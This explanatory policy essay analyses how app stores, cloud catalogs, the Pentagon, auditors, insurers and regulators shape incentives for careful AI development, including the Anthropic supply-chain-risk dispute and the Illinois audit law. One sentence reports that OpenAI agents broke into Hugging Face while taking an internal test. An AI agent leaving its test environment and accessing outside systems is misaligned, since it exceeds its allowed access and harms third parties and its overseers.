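The episode is a rough test of whether app stores treat large developers like small ones. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* raised the suspicion that Apple and Google go easy on rich companies with many users. Apple's record partly supports this. It removed two dozen little-known apps within days of a report about them, but gave xAI several chances to fix Grok and never carried out its threat to remove it. A milder response to Grok is defensible, since most of what the chatbot does is harmless, while a nudify app may have no purpose besides making nude images. But Grok's images reached far more people, because users posted them on a large social network.

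Apple watched the large and small developers about equally closely but penalized them differently. According to 9to5Mac, Apple contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, and it acted against the small apps only after an outside investigation. For a large developer, the likely penalty for breaking a store's rules is therefore a few weeks of negotiation. That may still be enough when the fix is easy, as it was for xAI, which could restrict a feature without retraining its model. A developer that had saved months by skipping safety tests would lose more by complying and could expect the store to hesitate before removing a popular app.

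The European Union has since banned nudification apps, and the ban took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban applies to tools offered through websites as well as apps, so a company can't avoid it by leaving the App Store. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a way for victims to have them removed. That law punishes people who share the images, while the European ban applies to the tools. The European ban is only days old, so nobody knows yet whether regulators will be stricter with a large developer than Apple was.

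### Microsoft's safety ranking

A distributor can also leave the decision to its customers. In June 2025, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, Sarah Bird, told the Financial Times that the company would soon rank the models it sells by safety. Microsoft already ranked them by quality, cost and speed on a leaderboard for customers of its Azure cloud service. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety* reported that the safety ranking was expected to influence which models customers buy.

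Microsoft launched a trial version 12 days after that report. It has a separate safety leaderboard and a chart that plots each model's safety against its quality, according to *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025). The chart improves on a separate safety table because customers looking for a capable model see its safety score at the same time. The tests measure how well a model resists producing harmful content and behavior, but not how carefully its developer tested it before release.

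Microsoft still labels the leaderboards a preview in its documentation and advises against relying on preview features for products in regular use. It has published no figures on how many customers look at the safety scores or have switched models because of them.

In the earlier two-developer example, a rating makes care profitable only if it moves sales worth more than 1 out of a market of 10. Suppose a catalog handles a fifth of the market. A careless developer with 7 in total sales would sell 1.4 through it, so more than 70 percent of its customers there would have to switch to the careful rival. A ranking in one catalog is unlikely to move that many customers alone, but it could add to the effect of similar rankings elsewhere.

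Microsoft applies its own standards for responsible AI when it evaluates the models it sells directly. It has not evaluated the rest of its catalog, including Anthropic's models and the open models from Hugging Face. A customer could easily assume that Microsoft has approved every model in the catalog.

Microsoft also scans prominent models for malware, security holes, hidden functions and signs of tampering, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. Microsoft explains that a bad model could compromise a customer's systems or Microsoft's own. This gives the company a stronger interest in these checks than in finding out whether a model would help someone attack a stranger, since neither Microsoft nor the customer would bear most of that harm.

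### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The Defense Department has shown that a large buyer can also push developers toward lower standards. In summer 2025, it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Of the four, only Anthropic already had its models in the department's classified systems, through the software company Palantir.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of the dispute that followed. Anthropic's terms let the department use its model, Claude, to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude.

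In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive defended the limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and a powerful model could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He also considered current models too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted that the department could switch to another supplier and offered to help it do so.

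The department held that its software had to be available for any lawful purpose, and that military decisions belonged to the government. This is a serious argument, because voters can't remove a company's executives and a commander needs to know in advance that a tool will work. But it supports choosing another supplier, and the department went much further.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military. He also threatened to use a law for products essential to national defense to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even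 business unrelated to the military.

The order to contractors made the penalty much larger than the loss of one contract. Anthropic told a court that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The cloud companies that distribute Claude are defense contractors, so the order, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from them and from much of its computing power. The department used an admission rule like Apple's, but it shut out a company for having too many safeguards.

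A large buyer that rewards developers for dropping their limits makes a race harder for anyone else to stop. In the original example, a developer that cuts corners gains 2 in sales at a private cost of 1, so a neutralizing rule has to cancel half of the gain. If the buyer gives another 2 to whichever developer drops its limits, the gain grows to 4, and the rule has to cancel three quarters of it.

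### What Anthropic's rivals agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses of its models: conducting domestic mass surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making other high-stakes decisions automatically. OpenAI said it would enforce these limits by running the models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff. It also said it had told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply chain risk.

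However, the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its clause on autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department's policy didn't require human control in some situation, that clause wouldn't either. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, and that weapons can't depend on a model that runs only in the cloud. *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, published within days by the news site Transformer, argued that the promised protection against mass surveillance was misleading at best.

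On March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment that rules out the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. That was one of Amodei's main concerns. The word "deliberate" leaves some room, but the department had now accepted in writing a limit close to one it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Public backlash may have helped. Claude's app had passed ChatGPT to reach first place in the App Store, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI published details of its contract under pressure from the backlash.

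The dispute is therefore weaker evidence of a race to the bottom than it first seems. The department did not reject every safeguard, and it punished Anthropic at least partly for refusing openly. But it had no trouble replacing the company. By May 1, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle had agreed to provide AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) quotes the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that it had been irresponsible to depend on one partner. Most of these contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell what limits the other companies kept.

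Michael told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September. He expected the rest to follow by the end of that month. He also said soldiers preferred ChatGPT to Claude, though he had a clear interest in saying so.

### Two courts, two answers

The department had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the government no longer claimed Anthropic had secret access to Claude once it was in military systems, and that officials had kept negotiating a contract after calling the company a danger. The government was also discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin agreed that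 the department could choose any supplier it liked, but found the broader measures "illegal and baseless". The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

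On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has overturned three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet, so Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon contracts under one law, although a judge has struck down its exclusion under the other.

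The outcome matters to companies that have never sold anything to the military. When a buyer objects to a safeguard and takes its business elsewhere, the developer loses one customer. If the buyer can also order its other suppliers not to deal with the developer, the developer can lose its distributors too.

### Ways around a distributor

Developers and users can often avoid a distributor. Grok and many nudify services have websites, so people could still have used them, less conveniently, if Apple had removed their apps. Developers also sell access to their models through programming interfaces, which let another company's software send requests directly to the model. An app maker can build a harmless-looking app on such an interface and change what it does after the store has approved it.

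Downloadable models are the hardest to control. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one privately and remove its safeguards with further training. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that found American companies of all sizes are adopting downloadable Chinese models because they are cheap, good and easy to customize. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The two Republican committee chairs behind the report call this a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work. They also warn that replacing the models later would take years.

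A company that downloads a model doesn't need a cloud catalog, so a strict catalog could lose customers without making anyone safer. In the earlier calculation for admission rules, a store's customers switch to the careful rival when the store shuts out a careless developer. If some of them follow the careless developer to its website instead, only those who stay count toward coverage. Suppose a store covers 40 percent of the market. If half of its customers stay, its effective coverage is 20 percent, still above the threshold of 1/7, or about 14 percent. If only a quarter stay, effective coverage falls to 10 percent, and the developer earns more by cutting corners and accepting exclusion.

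The share of users who stay with a distributor depends on how much trouble it is to go around it. Many iPhone users won't bother with a website if another app does the same job. A software company that wants to save money on millions of requests a day will download a model, and a person who wants help with a weapon will go to even more trouble. Distributors therefore have the most influence over casual users and the least over determined users who could do the greatest damage.

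### Dangers that arise before distribution

Visible misuse, such as an app that undresses people in photos, is the easiest harm for a distributor to police. An app store can test the app, victims can complain, and the developer can usually fix the problem by changing a feature. A cloud catalog can similarly test how easily models can be jailbroken and refuse to list those that do badly, although no large catalog appears to do so.

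Careless development is much harder to police from a store or catalog, because skipped tests may leave no trace in the model. A distributor could demand a report from independent testers before listing a model. But it would then depend on the quality of the report, and the developer might already have been using the model internally for months.

Some dangers never pass through a distributor. OpenAI's agents were taking a test inside OpenAI when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face runs one of the largest distribution channels for AI models, but no condition it could have placed on uploads would have stopped the agents. A developer can also keep a powerful model private and use it to speed up its research, which may give it a larger lead than any product would. A store could refuse the developer's later apps in response, but only if an employee, a regulator or the developer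 itself revealed how the model had been used.

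## Who pays the intermediary and what law stands behind it

An auditor working inside a developer could see things that never reach a store, such as skipped tests or a powerful model that only employees use. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The promise is voluntary, sets no date for finishing an audit, and lets each company pick its own auditor, much as a bond issuer picks a rating agency.

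### Choosing and paying an auditor

If the developer chooses the auditor, a law can at least stop the fee from depending on the result. Anthropic has proposed this in a draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results".

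Such a rule protects only the current year's fee. An auditor that makes $1 million a year in profit from a developer, and expects to keep it as a client for ten years, would lose $9 million if a harsh first report led the developer to drop it.

A public body could assign the auditors instead, as Senator Franken proposed for credit ratings. The developer would still pay but couldn't shop for a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. The auditor would have to please the public body, though, which might not want strict audits either. The Defense Department, for example, punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its models.

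The choice of auditors could also become political. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk.

Another option is to pay auditors for the violations they find. This rewards hard work, and the government pays nothing when they find none, but it also gives auditors a reason to exaggerate.

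### Paying for vigilance

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators, who work much like auditors, to the AI race modeled in *To regulate or not*. Every developer has to use an auditor, which can be either cheap or thorough. Being thorough costs the auditor 1 unit more. In the main example, a cheap auditor never catches careless developers, while a thorough one catches them 60 percent of the time and makes those it catches slow to half the speed of a careful developer.

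Developers see how thorough their auditor is before they decide how to behave. They can always be careful, always be careless, or be careful only under a thorough auditor. Over many rounds, auditors and developers tend to copy their more successful peers.

The government can't tell which auditors are thorough, and if it paid them all the same, those that spend less on audits would earn more. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two kinds of payment. In the first, the government pays a bounty only to an auditor that catches a careless developer. In the second, it gives every auditor a "vigilant" payment but takes it back if the auditor missed carelessness it should have caught. With payments of 1.2, auditors earn the following amounts.

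| Developers' behavior | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, cheap auditor | Vigilant payment, thorough auditor | Vigilant payment, cheap auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only under a thorough auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why the bounty fails. When an auditor becomes thorough, developers start to behave, so the auditor catches nobody and can't recover its costs. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because the auditor would never collect it. In the simulations, auditors stopped investing in thorough work and developers raced as if there were no auditors.

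With the vigilant payment, only the thorough auditor keeps the 1.2. In the simulations, many auditors became thorough, and careless development became less common but did not disappear. Once developers are careful out of habit, a cheap auditor earns more than a thorough one, as the first row shows, so auditors grow complacent and some developers become careless again.

The result depends on the government discovering every violation that an auditor misses. If the government discovers only a fraction d of them, an auditor that saves money by being less thorough often keeps its payment, and thorough work pays better only if the payment exceeds 1/d times the extra cost of being thorough. A government that found one missed violation in ten would have to pay more than ten times that extra cost. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government would need its own knowledge of the latest AI systems.

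They also acknowledge that nobody knows what share of violations real auditors would catch. The model leaves out bribery and collusion, although they warn that a developer racing for a large prize might offer a friendly auditor more than the government could. It also matches developers with auditors, so developers can't choose their own. Its 50 auditors and 50 developers learn by imitation, which poorly describes a market with a handful of frontier developers.

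### Regulatory markets

The idea of competing private regulators comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that governments can't turn their goals into technical rules quickly enough for AI. Industry bodies have the expertise, but voters can't hold them to account for decisions about how much risk to accept.

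Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes, and it keeps auditing them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulators can write rules, monitor companies and impose penalties, and competition gives them a reason to invent better methods. A bank regulator, for instance, could build software that automatically samples transactions.

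Companies that choose their own regulator may look for a lenient one. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the original version of the proposal, holds that the government would set how well private regulators must achieve public goals, leaving them to compete on matters such as price and convenience instead.

This works only if the government can measure the outcome. It can count fraudulent payments within months, but disasters are too rare to measure this way. If the goal were at most one disaster per thousand years of a developer's work, five developers that exactly met it would together cause one about every 200 years. A regulator could be ten times too lenient and still see no disasters for decades. American regulators officially recognized the large credit rating agencies too, but that did not keep them strict.

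The government could set goals for events that happen more often, such as successful jailbreaks or agents leaving their test environments. Regulators would then have a track record to defend, though a good record on small failures would not guarantee that large ones were unlikely. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every problem.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). From January 1, 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

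The developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer besides its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor also needs technical expertise in frontier AI safety (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published (Wilson Sonsini).

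The law also requires publication of the audit report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version, which the developer only has to keep for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Illinois may therefore struggle to tell a thorough auditor from a cursory one, and without that knowledge no state could use vigilant payments.

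The standard is a larger weakness. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits check whether companies follow their own published frameworks. If OpenAI used its clause on careless rivals to lower its safeguards, an auditor could check whether it had met the clause's conditions but could not object to the clause itself. Anthropic could likewise have dropped its promise to pause and still passed an audit. Audits may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises less is less likely to fail.

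Still, an auditor with access to internal records can find that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. Benchmark hosts, cloud companies and app stores can hardly do this. For promised tests, the law could raise the captured share from almost nothing to a substantial amount.

New York had passed a similar requirement, but the final law omitted it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU center. The center adds that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the fierce lobbying against the Illinois law. Both had reason to tolerate the law, because an audit that every large rival must also undergo puts neither at a disadvantage.

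### Government evaluators inside AI companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want the government to do the checking itself. On November 19, 2026, they published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a discussion draft followed.

The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release. Because the government would set the safety standards, a developer couldn't pass by weakening its own rules, as it could under the Illinois audit. The tests would also cover internal use, which distributors can't see.

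Public employees don't lose a client when they write a harsh report about a company, but they may still come to share the company's view of the risks or hope to work there later. Bova and colleagues note that the people qualified to regulate an industry are often those qualified to work in it.

Two other federal bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organizations. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced an earlier version of FRONTIER on July 23, 2026. Under that version, these organizations would have reported at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. If they found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

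California may combine the two approaches. The proposed Assure Act would put private auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). None of these bills has become law.

### Insurance

An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a reason to find out how careful they are. It could raise the private cost of cutting corners by charging more to a developer that skips tests. In the original example, a developer that cuts corners gains $2 billion in sales and loses $1 billion. An extra premium of more than $1 billion would make care more profitable without any other intermediary. With an extra premium of $500 million, a neutralizing rule would have to cancel one quarter of the sales advantage instead of one half.

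An insurer could also hire the auditor. The auditor would then have a client that loses money if the audit is too lenient.

So far, insurers have mostly responded to AI by refusing to cover it. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through the general and professional liability policies that businesses buy. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that some insurers sell policies specifically for AI but most companies haven't bought one. Kenneally runs a company that wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so she benefits if they take those risks seriously.

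Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard, where this omission could lead to disputes over claims.

A blanket exclusion does little to make cutting corners expensive. A business that loses its cover has to bear its own losses, so it may want a safer model, but no insurer rewards it for choosing one. An insurer could do more by excluding only models that lack a recent independent audit. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to develop a robust insurance market, mainly because Allen thinks such a market would help businesses adopt AI.

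Even a healthy market would have trouble pricing catastrophes, because insurers set premiums from past losses. If careful developers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and careless ones had twice that, five careful developers would have a 95 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, and five careless developers would have a 90 percent chance. After ten years without a disaster, an insurer would have almost no evidence about which group it was insuring.

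AI losses can also arrive together. Consider an insurer with 10,000 business customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million every year and can cover that from premiums. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year.

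Insurers cap what they will pay, which weakens the incentive that premiums give developers to be careful. If carelessness raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the expected damage rises by $100 million a year. An insurer that would pay at most $1 billion expects to lose only $1 million more a year, so it has no reason to raise the premium by much more. The developer has little reason to buy more cover, since it can't lose more than it owns.

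The law could require AI developers to share the cost of large accidents, as it does for nuclear plant operators in the United States. Each nuclear plant must carry private insurance, and if an accident exceeds that coverage, all the operators must share the remaining cost up to a legal limit. A similar pool would give AI developers a financial reason to watch each other. It would also need clear rules on when a developer is liable. The SAFE AI Act would supply some of these by making developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

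### When a joint refusal is illegal

American antitrust law usually allows a cloud company to decide on its own to refuse models without a safety certificate. A company with great market power has less freedom, especially in Europe, as in the case of Apple's tracking prompt. If several cloud companies agree to refuse together, their agreement may be a group boycott, which the Sherman Act of 1890 can prohibit.

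In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the American Gas Association had unfairly denied its burner a seal of approval and that gas utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The association's members included makers of competing burners, and the manufacturer alleged that the association's tests were not objective. The Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed. Cloud companies that withheld computing power from uncertified developers would be in an uncomfortably similar position to those utilities, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google also make competing models.

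A good motive isn't a sufficient defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. But courts allow many joint standards after weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court indicated that a joint exclusion is most suspect when the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. Intermediaries would be safer if the standard were objective, came from a body that no developer controls, and included a right of appeal, and if each company decided separately whether to apply it.

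A public standard reduces the risk further. If a law forbids cloud companies from serving uncertified developers, each company can obey it without making an agreement with the others. The CALM Act did something similar for broadcasters when it made a private loudness standard compulsory.

Informal encouragement from officials does not give companies immunity from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had colluded on prices, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval would not have protected the companies. The White House accord would therefore not protect its signers if they later arranged a boycott.

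Congress can also create exemptions. Roll Call reports that a 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and that a draft AI bill would extend the law through fiscal 2035. The exemption covers only information sharing, so it would not protect joint refusals.

### Would a strong law make intermediaries unnecessary?

If the law required thorough testing and punished developers that skipped it, nobody would need an app store or cloud company to remove the reward for cutting corners. In September 2026, ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, and other organizations urged Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards (ARI 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are roughly five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and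 more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

Bova and colleagues' model partly supports this. When they gave a government regulator the same detection rate as private ones, it deterred all careless development in the cases where society would want care. Private regulators deterred only some of it, though they interfered less where speed was worth the risk. But Bova and colleagues also found that excessive regulation stops being an important concern when AI can do great harm to outsiders. For catastrophic risks, a government regulator therefore seems better in their model, provided it detects carelessness as well as private regulators do.

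That condition may not hold. The Washington Examiner opinion article defends private verifiers by arguing that adequate tests don't exist yet, and that someone will have to develop them quickly and keep rebuilding them. Governments also move slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, while leading developers are often only months apart. The Institute for Security and Technology warns about a proposed framework under which developers could release a model if CAISI didn't finish its evaluation in time.

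Intermediaries can act sooner. Artificial Analysis can change its scoring between two releases, cloud companies see how many chips a customer uses every day, and Apple got xAI to change Grok within weeks. But speed and daily contact help only if the intermediary wants to be strict. Rating agencies, for example, were in constant contact with the banks and still overrated their mortgage securities.

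Whether a government or intermediaries should do the checking depends on how many companies need to be checked. A government could station evaluators in five frontier developers, and it has stronger reasons than a paid auditor to be strict with them. It could not inspect every AI app or downloadable model, so it would have to rely on app stores, model hubs and cloud catalogs to do that. A legal standard would also make it easier for these intermediaries to turn developers away, because a rejected developer could not move to a competing intermediary with looser rules.
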